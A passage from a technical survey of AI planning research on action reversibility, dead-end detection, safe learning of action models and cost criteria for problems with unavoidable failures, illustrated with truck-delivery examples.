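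Med and colleagues define an action as irreversible if any of its possible outcomes rules out a return. Picking up the package beside the canal is therefore irreversible, even though 99 attempts in 100 do no lasting damage. The test shows that all 11 actions in triangle tireworld are irreversible, so an agent that refused every irreversible action would never set out, even on the route that has spare tyres all the way along.

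Sometimes no single policy works for all starting states, even when the agent can always get back to the state it started in. If a coin showed heads before a toss, the agent can keep tossing until it shows heads again, and it can do the same for tails. But one policy can't do both, because a policy chooses actions from the current state alone. It would have to toss again after heads in case the coin started on tails, and after tails in case it started on heads, so it would never stop.

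An action can also erase the information needed to undo it. Suppose an action sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, whatever it was set to before. The resulting state is the same whether the earlier setting was 15 or 18, so no policy can reliably restore the right one. Med and colleagues prove that if an action changes something its preconditions do not mention, no single policy can guarantee a return from every state.

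All these questions are hard in the worst case. *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how hard they are for actions with several possible outcomes. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues) does the same for templates such as "load package *p* onto truck *t* at place *l*", each of which stands for many actions.

| Question | Complexity |
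|---|---|
| One outcome per action: can the agent always get back? | PSPACE-complete |
| Several outcomes: might it get back? | PSPACE-complete |
| Several outcomes: will it certainly get back? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Several outcomes: does one policy guarantee it for all starting states? | EXPTIME-hard, and in NEXPTIME |
| Templates with a fixed set of objects: can the agent always get back? | EXPSPACE-complete |
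| Templates with any objects and any condition on the state | Undecidable |
| Templates with one undo plan for every state | PSPACE-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem's description, however long it takes. Deciding whether an ordinary planning problem has a solution is also PSPACE-complete, so in these cases checking for a way back is about as hard as planning. EXPTIME allows exponential time, and EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. NEXPTIME contains the problems for which a computer can check a guessed solution in exponential time. A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

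Allowing only short reverse plans makes both planning and reversibility checking easier, but Morak and colleagues showed in 2020 that reversibility checking is then harder than planning. A planner can quickly check a short plan from one starting state, but a claim of reversibility may cover exponentially many states.

The result in the last row of the table reduces the testing needed for large problems. Morak and colleagues showed that an undo plan works for a whole template exactly when it works for a single example with distinct objects. If unloading always undoes the loading of one package onto one truck, the agent doesn't need to repeat the test for each truck in a fleet of a thousand.

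### What it costs to get back

Even a guaranteed return may have too high a cost to be useful. Canonaco and colleagues therefore give each action two budgets. The weak budget is the lowest cost of a way back that could work, measured from the outcome where that cost is highest. The strong budget is the highest cost the agent could face under the best policy that guarantees a return.

For their shopping agent, returning an item costs 10 and every other action costs 1.

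| Action | Possible result | Cheapest way back | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the item to the cart | Item in cart | Remove it | 1 |
| Add the item to the cart | Item no longer available | Search again | 1 |
| Place the order | Not yet shipped | Cancel, search, add | 3 |
| Place the order | Shipped | Return, search, add | 12 |

The weak and strong budgets for adding an item are both 1, because the agent can undo either result with one step that always works. Placing an order has a weak budget of 12 but no finite strong budget, because adding the item again can fail any number of times.

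The strong budget is finite exactly when some policy that guarantees a return contains no loops, so even a small chance of failure can make it unbounded. Canonaco and colleagues do not consider averages, because their models contain no probabilities. If adding the item fails one time in ten, and each attempt takes a search and an addition, getting back from a shipped order takes 10 + 2/0.9 actions on average, or about 12.2. If adding fails 99 times in 100, the average is 210. The strong budget is unbounded in both cases, but an agent that knew the probabilities could accept the first risk and refuse the second.

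Canonaco and colleagues also give a quick test for rejecting an action that would cost too much to undo. Returning to the state before an action makes the action's preconditions true again, so the test calculates a lower bound on the cost of making them true. If this bound is above the budget, so is the cost of a full return. When every step costs 1 and the budget is 1, the test rejects 788 of the 1,178 benchmark actions to which it applies. With a budget of 10, it rejects only 64. An action it does not reject may still cost more than the budget to undo.

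The full benchmark has 1,871 actions from 20 planning domains. The researchers tested whether each action has a policy that undoes it in every state.

| Result | Actions |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed return with a limit on the cost | 383 |
| Guaranteed return with no limit found | 506 |
| Possible return, no guarantee found | 11 |
| Irreversible | 158 |
| Unclassified | 813 |

These proportions depend heavily on the choice of test problems. Of the 506 actions with a guaranteed return but no limit on its cost, 504 come from a single domain about air travel. Excluding that domain raises the share of actions with a finite strong budget from 20% to 34%, and the unclassified share from 43% to 51%. When every step cost 1, the finite strong budgets the researchers found were never more than 2, so returning took at most two steps.

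The tests left 813 actions unclassified because their conditions are hard to meet and they search only part of the problem, not because they ran out of time. On a laptop, the tests for a possible return and for irreversibility took less than a tenth of a second per action on average, and the test for a guaranteed return took about four seconds.

As in the thermostat example, 693 of the 1,871 actions change something their preconditions do not mention. No single policy is guaranteed to undo them in every state, so the researchers did not run the two reversibility tests on them. Of the other 1,178 actions, 278 failed the test for a possible return. Only the irreversibility test remained for these 278 and the earlier 693, and it settled 158 of the 971.

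The requirement to cover every state is strict because it includes combinations of facts that can never occur. In a block-stacking domain, 185 of the 190 actions remained unclassified. Hoffmann lists the deterministic version of this domain among those in which every action is invertible.

The reversibility tests also restrict the search for an undo policy to variables in the action's preconditions. Chrpa and colleagues proved that this loses nothing for actions with a single outcome and a fixed reverse plan, but it can rule out policies that would work. Med and colleagues describe an agent that moves from A to B and can get back either directly or through C, depending on the position of a switch. A policy that takes account of the switch always gets the agent back to A, but the restricted search does not find this policy because it leaves the switch out.

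The irreversibility test is inconclusive for a different reason. It ignores many of the conditions on other actions, so it may find a way back that does not exist and fail to prove that an irreversible action is irreversible.

### When even an easier problem has no solution

A planner may test millions of states for dead ends, so each test has to be quick. One common approach is to check whether even an easier version of the problem has no solution.

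Hoffmann analyzes a relaxation in which actions add facts but never delete any. In the relaxed problem, a truck that drives from A to B is then at both places. Every real plan also solves the relaxed problem, because the same steps make at least the same facts true. If the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the real one, and the state is a dead end. The test is fast because the set of true facts can only grow. It applies every applicable action, adds the new facts, and repeats until it reaches the goal or nothing changes.

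The table shows this for two dead ends. In the first, the truck is in the walled industrial estate carrying the package, which has to reach the customer's house. In the second, the truck has to deliver a package from B to C but has one unit of fuel and no way to get more.

| Round | New facts in the estate | New facts with one unit of fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Truck at yard 1, package on truck | Truck at A, fuel in tank, package at B |
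| 1 | Truck at yard 2, package at yard 1 | Truck at B, truck at C |
| 2 | Package at yard 2 | Package on truck |
| 3 | None | Package at A, package at C |

The test recognizes the dead end in the estate, because the set of facts stops growing before the package reaches the house. It misses the dead end caused by too little fuel. The truck needs two units of fuel, one for the drive to B and one for the drive to C, but in the relaxed problem driving never uses up fuel. The relaxed problem has a four-step solution, so the state looks only four steps from the goal.

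In 24 of the 30 domains Hoffmann studied, the relaxation recognizes every dead end, though many of these domains have no dead ends. The other six contain unrecognized dead ends, which can be arbitrarily deep, meaning that an agent can pass through any number of dead-end states before the relaxation recognizes one. These results assume that the planner finds the shortest relaxed plan, which is hard to compute, but Hoffmann proves that FF's faster approximation recognizes exactly the same dead ends.

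The relaxation also works for problems with chance, after all-outcomes determinization. If the relaxed version of the determinized problem has no solution, no policy has any chance of reaching the goal. The test doesn't detect smaller risks, so it doesn't flag the truck beside the canal, where the goal is still reachable.

A stricter test tracks which pairs of facts can be true together. In the fuel problem, the truck can be at B and it can have fuel, but not both at once, because getting to B uses up its only unit. Tracking all pairs reveals this dead end. This takes more computation, since a problem with 1,000 facts has 499,500 pairs, and it still misses some dead ends that only show up in combinations of three or more facts. *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency* describes another test with an adjustable limit *k*. It runs in polynomial time for any fixed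 *k*, and a higher *k* detects more unsolvable problems but takes longer.

### Traps and learned warnings

All of these tests repeat much of their work in every new state. Lipovetzky, Muise and Geffner (2016), in *Traps, Invariants, and Dead-Ends*, do the work in advance by looking for traps. A trap is a condition that, once true, stays true whatever the agent does. "The truck is at yard 1 or yard 2" is a trap because no road leads out of the estate. If the goal is the house, the trap rules out the goal, so every state that satisfies it is a dead end. The condition is still a trap if the goal is yard 2, but the states are not dead ends. When the goal changes, a planner can therefore keep its list of traps and check only which ones rule out the new goal.

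Running out of fuel can also create a trap. Suppose the truck has used its last unit of fuel before delivering the package from B to C. The trap is "the tank is empty, and the package is either at B or on the truck at B". The agent can keep loading and unloading the package at B, but the condition stays true and the package never reaches C.

Lipovetzky and colleagues search for traps made up of alternatives like these, each with at most *k* facts. The one for the empty tank needs *k* = 3. The computation grows exponentially with *k*. With 100 facts, there are 4,950 combinations of two, 161,700 of three and 3.9 million of four. The planner runs this search once, before it starts. Afterwards, it only checks whether a state satisfies a condition, whereas it would have to repeat the single-fact and pair tests in every state. In preliminary experiments, Lipovetzky and colleagues found the method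 effective at identifying dead ends.

Marcel Steinmetz and Jörg Hoffmann instead let the planner learn from dead ends it meets while searching. When the planner has explored everything it can reach from a state without finding the goal, it has proved that the state is a dead end. It then adds combinations of facts to its test until the test recognizes that state. In the fuel problem, four of the 28 possible pairs of facts are enough, including "truck at B with fuel". The expanded test may also recognize dead ends that the planner has not explored yet. Because the search happens inside the model, the agent can learn from thousands of failures before it takes any real action.

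SixthSense, by Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, looks for short combinations of facts that make any state containing them a dead end. One example is "the package is in the canal", wherever the truck is. The program uses machine learning to propose combinations, and adopts one only if a check shows that the goal is unreachable even from a situation in which every fact compatible with the combination is true. Competition problems can have millions of dead ends, but the researchers found that a dozen or two of these combinations were typically enough to describe them.

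Simon Ståhlberg, Guillem Francès and Jendrik Seipp went further in 2021 and learned formulas for whole domains. Their program explores small problems completely, labels each state as solvable or unsolvable, and learns a formula that separates the two groups. The planner can then apply the formula to problems too large to explore completely. The formulas were often highly accurate, and for some domains one can prove that they identify exactly the unsolvable states. Without a proof, a formula that fits every small problem may still be wrong about a large one.

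### Missed dead ends and false alarms

A test for dead ends can miss a dead end, or it can give a false alarm about a state from which the goal is reachable. The relaxation, the traps and SixthSense give no false alarms if the model is right, but they can all miss dead ends. Formulas learned without a proof can make both kinds of error.

It makes sense for a planner to avoid false alarms, because discarding a solvable state may lose the only solution, while missing a dead end usually only wastes search time. A missed dead end is much worse for an agent about to act, because the agent cannot back out of a real state as the planner backs out of an imagined one. A false alarm means that the agent takes a detour or gives up a task it could have done. An agent should therefore not treat a state as safe just because a dead-end test has found nothing wrong. The planner has already discarded the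 dead ends it recognized, so any that remain among the agent's options are ones the test missed.

Reversibility tests suit a cautious agent better. Since reversible actions cannot lead from a solvable state into a dead end, the agent can take the actions that pass and treat all the others as irreversible. However, it can end up refusing many actions. In Canonaco and colleagues' benchmark, an agent that asked a human about every action without a finite strong budget would ask about 1,488 of the 1,871 actions, or 80%. If it also accepted guaranteed returns with no limit on the cost, it would still ask about 52%. Some real-time planners can instead stay within reach of states already known to be safe.

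Even a valid method can give wrong answers if its program has a bug. Med and colleagues published an erratum that changes their results for two of the 20 domains, where actions they had classified as strongly reversible are only weakly reversible. Canonaco and colleagues also found that the earlier software left out some outcomes in which nothing changes. Those outcomes matter because they can force the agent to try again, perhaps many times. To guard against such mistakes, some planners that report a problem as unsolvable also produce a certificate that a separate program can check.

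### Proofs about the model

All these proofs are about the action model, which may differ from the world. If the model leaves out the fuel that driving uses, every drive passes the test for invertible actions, and the agent can strand itself on a journey it has proved it can undo. If the model leaves out a breakdown service, the agent may treat a breakdown as a dead end and give up on a goal it could have reached by calling for help.

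A sound model has no false transitions, so any way back it shows is real, but a dead end may have an exit that the model leaves out. A complete model has no missing transitions, so any dead end it shows is real, but a way back may depend on a step that does not exist. To establish both that actions can be undone and that states are dead ends, an agent needs a model that is sound and complete, at least for the actions and states in question.

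An agent without a reliable model can estimate reversibility from experience, as some reinforcement learning agents do, or use labels that programmers attach to software tools. But it can rely on an undo plan only if it has a model without false transitions, and it has to get that model without making the mistakes the model is meant to prevent.

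## Learning action models that yield only sound plans

An agent can learn a model without false transitions, and make no mistakes while learning it, from records of someone else acting in the same world. Stern and Juba study an agent that has no description of its actions, only records of plans that worked, such as a log of a human operator driving the truck. Each record gives the complete state before and after every action. Given a new task, the agent must either produce a plan that is certain to work or report that it has none.

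Stern and Juba assume that each action has one outcome, that its preconditions are a list of facts that must all hold, and that its effects are a list of facts it makes true.

### What a successful action reveals

If a fact was false on any recorded occasion when an action succeeded, it isn't a precondition of that action. The real preconditions must therefore be among the facts that held every time the action succeeded. These successes can't narrow the list further, because a fact that always held may be required or may have held by coincidence.

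Any fact that became true when the agent took the action must be an effect. A fact that was false afterwards on any occasion cannot be one. If *s* is the state before action *a* and *s′* the state after it, these limits are:

∅ ⊆ pre(*a*) ⊆ ⋂ *s*

⋃ (*s′* \ *s*) ⊆ eff(*a*) ⊆ ⋂ *s′*

The unions and intersections cover every recorded use of *a*, and *s′* \ *s* is the set of facts that are true after the action but not before it.

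In Stern and Juba's conservative model, an action's preconditions are all the facts that held every time the action was taken in the records, and its effects are only the changes that appear in those records.

### Three records of a truck

In Stern and Juba's first record, the truck starts at A and the package is at B. The truck drives to B, loads the package, drives to C and unloads it. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) uses this record and two others, in which the truck and the package both start at A. In one, the truck drives to B and then to C without the package. In the other, it loads the package and drives to B.

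The table shows which preconditions the conservative model contains as the agent reads the three records in this order.

| Action | After record 1 | After record 2 | After record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from A to B | Truck at A, package at B | Truck at A | Truck at A |
| Load at B | Truck at B, package at B | No change | No change |
| Drive from B to C | Truck at B, package on truck | Truck at B | Truck at B |
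| Unload at C | Truck at C, package on truck | No change | No change |
| Load at A | Action unknown | Action unknown | Truck at A, package at A |

After the first record, the agent can only repeat that delivery or part of it. The second record shows that the truck can make both drives wherever the package is. With the third, the agent can deliver a package from A to C by loading it, driving to B and then to C, and unloading it. Nobody has carried out that whole plan before, but it is certain to work.

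Now suppose the truck is at C and the package is at B. A four-step plan exists, starting with a drive from C to B, but the truck never leaves C in the records. The model therefore doesn't include that drive, and the agent finds no plan. The model still lacks seven of the twelve actions in this world.

A familiar action can also have too many preconditions in the learned model. If the truck's headlights happened to be on during every recorded drive, the model lists having the headlights on as a precondition for driving.

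### Why every plan from the model works

If the model permits an action in state *s*, every precondition it lists for that action holds in *s*. The list includes all the real preconditions, so the action is possible in *s*.

The model also has to predict the next state correctly. If a record shows the action changing a variable, such as the position of the package, the model predicts the same change, which is right because the action has the same effects every time.

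If no record shows an action changing a variable, the model predicts that the action will leave it unchanged. This could be wrong only if the action sets the variable to some value *v* and the variable already equaled *v* before every recorded use. But the model would then list *v* as a precondition, because it held every time, and permit the action only where the variable already equals *v*. Setting it to *v* again changes nothing, so the prediction is still correct.

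The model therefore contains no false transitions, so any plan that reaches the goal in the model also reaches it in the real world.

Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees illustrates the less obvious half of the proof. If the thermostat was already at 20 in every record, the agent can't tell that the action affects it. But the model permits the action only when the thermostat is at 20, so missing this effect does no harm.

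Juba and colleagues prove that no other safe model consistent with the same records permits more. If the headlights were on during every recorded drive, the records would be the same in a world where driving requires headlights, and a learner that permitted driving without them would be unsafe there. To refuse fewer tasks, an agent needs more records, stronger assumptions or some willingness to take risks.

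### How many records are enough

Stern and Juba also give a number of records that is enough for the agent to solve most tasks:

*m* ≥ (2 ln *d*)|*A*|/ε × (|*X*| + log₂(2|*A*|/δ))

Here *m* is the number of records, |*A*| the number of actions, |*X*| the number of variables, and *d* the largest number of values any variable can take. ε is the share of solvable tasks for which the agent may fail to find a plan, and δ is the probability that the records are so unrepresentative that the agent fails on a larger share. The records and the future tasks must be drawn independently from the same distribution.

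With 20 actions, 15 variables of 4 values each, and ε = δ = 0.05, the first factor is 2.77 × 20/0.05, or about 1,109, and the second is 15 + log₂ 800, or about 24.6. Multiplying them gives about 27,300 records. An agent with that many records has at least a 95% chance of being able to solve at least 95% of new tasks. Halving ε doubles the number of records required, and halving δ adds only about 1,100.

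Every plan is sound, even if the agent has only one record, so neither ε nor δ is the risk that a plan fails. With only one record, though, the agent will find very few plans. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of task that whoever produced the records could solve.

The figure of 27,300 is far higher than most agents would need. The proof considers every list of preconditions the learner might end up with, bounds the probability that each bad list survives, and adds up these bounds. With 15 four-valued variables, a single action has 5^15 possible lists, or about 30 billion, because it can require any one of the four values of each variable or none. The sum counts each bad list separately, although one record can rule out most of them at once. The bound also has to hold for every distribution of tasks, including ones where the informative cases are rare.

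The number of records that can make the model more permissive gives a better idea of how much there is to learn. Each record containing a step that the model did not permit either adds a new action or removes at least one false precondition. Each of the 20 actions has at most 15 preconditions once it has appeared, so this can happen at most 20 + 20 × 15 = 320 times. If an operator demonstrated every solvable task that the agent refused, the agent would need at most 320 demonstrations.

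### Actions with parameters

Stern and Juba's method learns about each drive separately, so it can't use a record of one truck to learn about another. Juba and colleagues' version, SAM (safe action model) learning, learns templates such as "drive truck *t* from place *x* to place *y*". It considers only preconditions and effects that it can state using the template's parameters. The drive template has no parameter for a package, so packages can't appear in its preconditions.

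This makes learning much faster. SAM learning gets the complete template for driving from the single record in which the truck drives from A to B to C without the package. The template covers any truck, loaded or empty, and any two places, even though no loaded truck moves in that record. The agent relies on the assumption that the parameters include everything that matters. If a bridge can carry an empty truck but not a loaded one, that assumption is false and a plan can fail.

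The number of records needed no longer depends on how many trucks, packages or places there are. For the delivery example with ε = δ = 0.05, Juba and colleagues' bound is 324 records.

Their tests needed one or two. They took twelve domains from planning competitions, produced records by solving problems with the real model, and gave the learner one step at a time until its model was equivalent to the real one. For comparison, they did the same with FAMA, which finds a model that could explain the records but doesn't guarantee that its plans will work. The table shows the largest problem they tested in six of the domains.

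| Problem | Records: SAM | Records: FAMA | Steps: SAM | Steps: FAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking 14 blocks | 1 | 2 | 42 | 72 |
| Two robots on a 5 × 4 tiled floor | 1 | 2 | 16 | 52 |
| Parking 14 cars at 8 curbs | 2 | 3 | 72 | 98 |
| Four trucks, 15 packages, 30 places | 1 | 1 | 24 | 30 |
| Sokoban on a 9 × 9 grid | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Tower of Hanoi with 6 disks | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

SAM learning needed only one record in every domain except parking. But the researchers knew when to stop because they could compare the learned model with the real one. An agent without the real model can't tell whether its own is complete or still includes preconditions that aren't required.

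They also chose only domains in which each parameter always stands for a different object. Suppose a record shows someone transferring money from an account to itself, and the account then has an alert on it. The record doesn't show whether the alert belongs to the sender or the recipient. Until another record shows which is right, an extended version of SAM learning permits such an action only where both answers lead to the same result. In the worst case, the resulting model is exponentially larger.

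### Chance, conditions, numbers and missing facts

Real actions often break Stern and Juba's assumptions, and later researchers have relaxed them one at a time. The table shows how each relaxation affects the guarantee.

| What the learner has to handle | What it guarantees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random outcomes | With high probability, every estimated range contains the true probability | Each action needs many repetitions |
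| Effects that depend on conditions | Every plan works | The number of records grows exponentially with the size of the conditions |
| Quantities such as fuel | Every plan works, apart from rounding errors | No number of records is enough for some preconditions |
| Facts missing from some records | Every plan works | More records, and no plans at all if a fact is always missing |

Random effects weaken the guarantee the most. An effect that did not occur in a record may still occur next time, so the agent can never rule it out. *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds* (Juba and Stern, 2022) therefore presents SAM+, an algorithm that estimates a range for each effect's probability. If an effect never occurred in *n* trials, the upper end of its range is ln(1/δ)/*n*.

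Suppose 100 recorded pickups beside the canal include no dropped packages. With δ = 0.05, the agent can conclude only that the risk of a drop is at most 3%. If the ranges for 8 facts and 12 actions must all be right at once with 95% probability, the limit rises to about 8.3%. The caution is reasonable because a true risk of 1% would produce no drops in 100 pickups about 37% of the time.

The planner can then search for the policy with the best success rate under the worst probabilities in those ranges. Juba and Stern prove that, with enough records, SAM+ allows policies that succeed almost as often as the recorded ones, or more often. If the operators lost one package in ten, the agent may lose as many. The records also have to include failures. If the operators deleted every run in which a package fell into the canal, the estimated limit on that risk would approach zero as the log grew,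 while the real risk stayed at 1%.

*An Example of the SAM+ Algorithm for Learning Action Models* (2022) describes a robot that fetches coffee and may get wet if it goes out without an umbrella, and no action dries it. After 100 repetitions of each of four records, the probability that leaving without the umbrella has some particular unseen effect could still be as high as 0.8%, which may be too high when the damage is permanent.

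SAM+ also assumes that an action's effects on different facts are independent. Loading a package with a gripper violates this assumption, because whenever the package gets onto the truck it also leaves the ground. Deng and Juba's *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* (2026) instead allows each action a small number of possible outcomes, each of which can change any number of facts together. Their model permits an action only in states where the model's predictions are accurate.

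When an effect depends on a condition, the guarantee stays strict but learning becomes much harder. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. The paper's algorithm, Conditional-SAM, lists every condition that might trigger each effect and removes those the records rule out. If no recorded patient has the rare blood type, the learned model does not permit the medicine for anyone with that blood type.

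The user has to specify the maximum number of facts in a condition. With 20 facts, 20 actions and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1.2 million records for a maximum of one fact, 33 million for two and 528 million for three. Mordoch and colleagues prove that no learner that is certain to be safe can avoid this growth in the worst case.

Once again, far fewer records were enough in tests, but planners couldn't always find plans with the learned models. With at most 100 records per domain, the researchers' planners solved every test problem in three of the six domains. They solved 25% in a road-building domain, 16% in one about carrying objects in a briefcase, and none in a logic puzzle. In the road-building and briefcase domains, the learned preconditions held in at least 99% of the states where the real ones did, so the models were hardly too strict. The planners probably ran out of time or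 memory because the preconditions were so complicated. In the road-building domain, more records even made the results worse, because they added a complicated action for destroying roads to the model.

Numbers such as fuel levels and weights can take infinitely many values, so the agent can't see them all. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) presents N-SAM, which assumes that numeric preconditions are linear inequalities, all of which must hold. Under this assumption, an action that is possible at two points is possible everywhere on the line between them. If the truck has made a drive with 10 litres of fuel and with 50, and nothing else differed, the agent can safely make it with 30. The agent won't try it with 60, although a person would know that more fuel does no harm. N-SAM learns numeric effects by linear regression.

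When there are *n* numeric variables, N-SAM permits an action only after seeing at least *n* + 1 suitably varied examples of it. The improved version, N-SAM*, permits an action after one example, though at first only in the recorded situation, and no safe learner can do better with the same records.

Some simple preconditions still can't be learned with a sample bound of this kind. One example is a requirement that one quantity not exceed another, such as that a cargo's weight not exceed a truck's limit. Suppose the recorded combinations of two quantities all lie on a circle. No combination lies between others, so for each one, some possible inequality excludes it and allows all the rest. If new tasks also fall on the circle, the agent has to refuse nearly all of them, however many records it has. Separate limits on each quantity, such as at least 10 litres of fuel and at most 2 tonnes of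 cargo, don't cause this problem.

The last extension, from Le, Juba and Stern (2024) in *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability*, handles incomplete records. It applies the SAM rules to a fact only when the record shows its value both before and after the action. A fact that was false before an action can't be a precondition, but if its value afterwards is missing, the agent keeps it as a precondition as a precaution, because the action may have made it true. The number of records needed rises by a factor of 1/η, where η is the lowest probability that a record shows a relevant fact both before and after an action. If each value is missing half the time at random, η is 1/4 and the agent needs four times as many records.

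If a fact is missing from every record, any action might require it to be true or require it to be false, so no safe model can permit any action. Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner (2025), in *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States*, avoid this problem for facts that follow from recorded ones. In a sliding-tile puzzle, for example, the records may omit the position of the blank, but the positions of the tiles determine it.

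### Learning by trying uncertain actions

The conservative model is at the pessimistic end of the range that the records allow. An optimistic learner starts at the other end, assuming that an action will work and trying it unless there is evidence against it. Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman took this approach in 2008 and, according to Stern and Juba, proved a limit on how many interactions may fail before the planner becomes both sound and complete. Stern and Juba's own agent never fails, but it may never become complete.

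An optimistic agent whose truck is at C would try driving to B and succeed. It might also try to load a package that is across town. That attempt would fail harmlessly, and the agent would learn that at least one of the facts that were false at the time is a precondition, but not which one.

Aineto and Scala keep a sound model and a complete model, one at each end of the range, and use failed attempts to improve the complete one. The plan for the truck at C exists only in the complete model, so it might not work. The agent can see which untested step the plan depends on, and can test that step, ask someone or give up.

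Testing is acceptable if the agent can recover from a failure, but it can't prove this without already knowing what the action does.

*Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents OHCAM, an optimistic learner that keeps several possible models and favours actions for which their predictions differ most. A wrong prediction makes a model less likely without eliminating it, so one faulty observation does little harm. In tests on six planning domains, OHCAM's models solved substantially more tasks than those learned by the methods it was compared with, and it worked on a real robot arm.

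Jewett and colleagues argue that many effects of actions depend on details of a particular place that nobody could record in advance. In their example, a robot wipes a plate with a sponge. If the sponge is dirty, the plate gets dirtier, and if a soda can is on the plate, the robot knocks it off. A safe learner would avoid wiping the plate until someone else had recorded such cases. OHCAM's robot learns about them by trying, which is acceptable if it knocks off a soda can but not if it knocks off a glass vase.

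Some robot control methods combine a safe model with exploration. The agent in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) keeps every model of its motion that fits the data so far. It considers only policies that are safe under all of these models and that end in a set of safe states. It follows one that will take it somewhere the models' predictions still differ, then discards the models that don't fit the new data. It stops exploring when no safe policy leads to a difference larger than a chosen tolerance.

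SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), starts from policies that are already safe. It estimates safety pessimistically and adds a reward for exploring. In a test on real hardware, it improved its performance while staying within its safety limit. Other experiments show that more pessimism restricts exploration.

These methods need more initial knowledge than a set of records provides. Juba and colleagues point out that safe exploration generally requires strong prior beliefs about the world, which are reasonable for low-level movement but don't suit planning with discrete facts. A robot that can safely turn at one speed can usually turn slightly faster and learn from the difference, but it can't first try a slightly smaller version of loading a package.

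### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof covers only the recorded variables. Le and colleagues show that the agent refuses every action if a listed variable's value is always missing. But if the records have no column for fuel, the model permits every recorded drive even when the tank is empty.

Errors in the records are just as dangerous. Suppose a sensor wrongly reports a fact as false once in a thousand readings, and the fact is a real precondition of an action that appears 3,000 times. Then there is about a 95% chance that at least one record shows the action succeeding without it. SAM learning removes a precondition after a single such record, so more data makes the problem worse. Juba and colleagues think an extended version could handle random errors if their rate is known, or is the same for every fact, but safety would then be highly probable rather than guaranteed.

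The world may also change after the records end. If the truck crossed a bridge 500 times before the bridge closed to trucks, the model still permits the crossing. Recording successful trips elsewhere won't correct this, because SAM learning removes preconditions and never adds them back, so someone has to notice the change and discard the old records.

A sound plan can also achieve its stated goal and still be bad. If the goal is only "the package is at C", the agent may leave the package outside in the rain. The word "safe" can be misleading here, because a safe action model makes accurate predictions but can still allow harmful plans. Once the trigger for the allergic reaction can be learned from the records, the model predicts the reaction correctly and may permit the medicine. A plan that causes the reaction is then sound if the goal is only to cure the flu. Mordoch and colleagues note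 that an accurate model makes it possible to enforce ordinary safety requirements during planning, but somebody has to state these requirements or penalize side effects in general.

Finally, someone has to take risks to produce the records. The agent can learn which patients react badly to the medicine only if someone has already given it to such patients. If each recorded run carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident, collecting 27,300 of them would cause about 27 accidents. Relying on such records may be acceptable if they already exist, or if skilled people can produce them more safely than the agent could. It is harder to justify when nobody has done the task before, because the first people to try it have no sound plan either.

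## When a guaranteed plan is worth the tasks it refuses

An agent with a safe action model completes every task it accepts, but it may refuse many. Judging whether that is a good trade requires a common scale for failures and refusals. Planning researchers usually rank policies by expected cost, the average total cost of reaching the goal. This measure stops working when the goal may become unreachable.

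### Why expected cost breaks down

Suppose a truck adds 1 unit of cost every hour until it delivers its package. In a dead end it never delivers, so its total cost is infinite. Any policy that might reach a dead end therefore has an infinite average cost, however small the chance. Minimizing expected cost still works if some policy avoids every dead end, because only such a policy has a finite expected cost. But if every policy risks a dead end, they all have infinite expected cost, and a policy with a 1% chance of reaching one ranks no better than a policy with a 99% chance.

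If staying in a dead end costs nothing, expected cost is finite, but minimizing it can favor a policy that usually fails. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) gives an example with three policies for reaching a goal. Two succeed 95% of the time, at expected costs of 1.1 and 2.1. The third succeeds only 5% of the time, but its first step has a cost of −1, so its expected cost is −0.9. A planner that minimizes expected cost therefore picks the third policy.

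Discounting is a common way to keep the cost of a dead end finite. It multiplies each cost by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. A dead end that costs 1 unit per step then costs 1/(1 − γ) in total, or 20 units if γ is 0.95. This total acts as a penalty for failure, though nobody chose its size for that purpose. Teichteil-Königsbuch found that discounting led to the safest policies in two competition problems, where all dead ends cost the same, but not in a grid of rooms whose doors could close permanently, where some dead ends cost more per step than others.

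### Three roads and no safe one

A small example shows how the main alternatives differ. A truck can take any of three roads to a customer but cannot switch roads on the way. It may break down on any of them, and a breakdown is final.

| Road | Chance of arriving | Cost if it arrives | Cost if it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain road | 90% | 10 | 30 |
| Coast road | 90% | 11 | 1 |
| Forest track | 80% | 4 | 4 |

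The simplest objective is to maximize the chance of reaching the goal. This rules out the forest track but leaves the other two roads tied.

Kolobov et al. and Teichteil-Königsbuch break such ties by the average cost of successful runs, so their truck takes the mountain road, which has an average cost of 10 rather than 11. The planner first calculates *P\**(*s*), the highest chance of reaching the goal from each state *s*, and keeps only the actions that preserve it. It then multiplies the probability of each outcome *s′* by *P\**(*s′*)/*P\**(*s*), so that the average covers only successful runs. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a state with a 90% chance of success and to one with a 30% chance. The overall chance is 60%, so the better state's probability becomes 50% × 90/60 = 75%, which is its share of the successful runs.

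A planner that only checks whether each step preserves the chance of success might wait forever, because an action that changes nothing also preserves it. Teichteil-Königsbuch proves that the second stage removes policies that wait forever if every step before the goal has a positive cost.

*Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) also puts the chance of success first. But its criterion includes the cost of failed runs up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable, as *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) explains. Under this criterion, the mountain road costs 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12 on average and the coast road costs 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10, so the truck takes the coast road.

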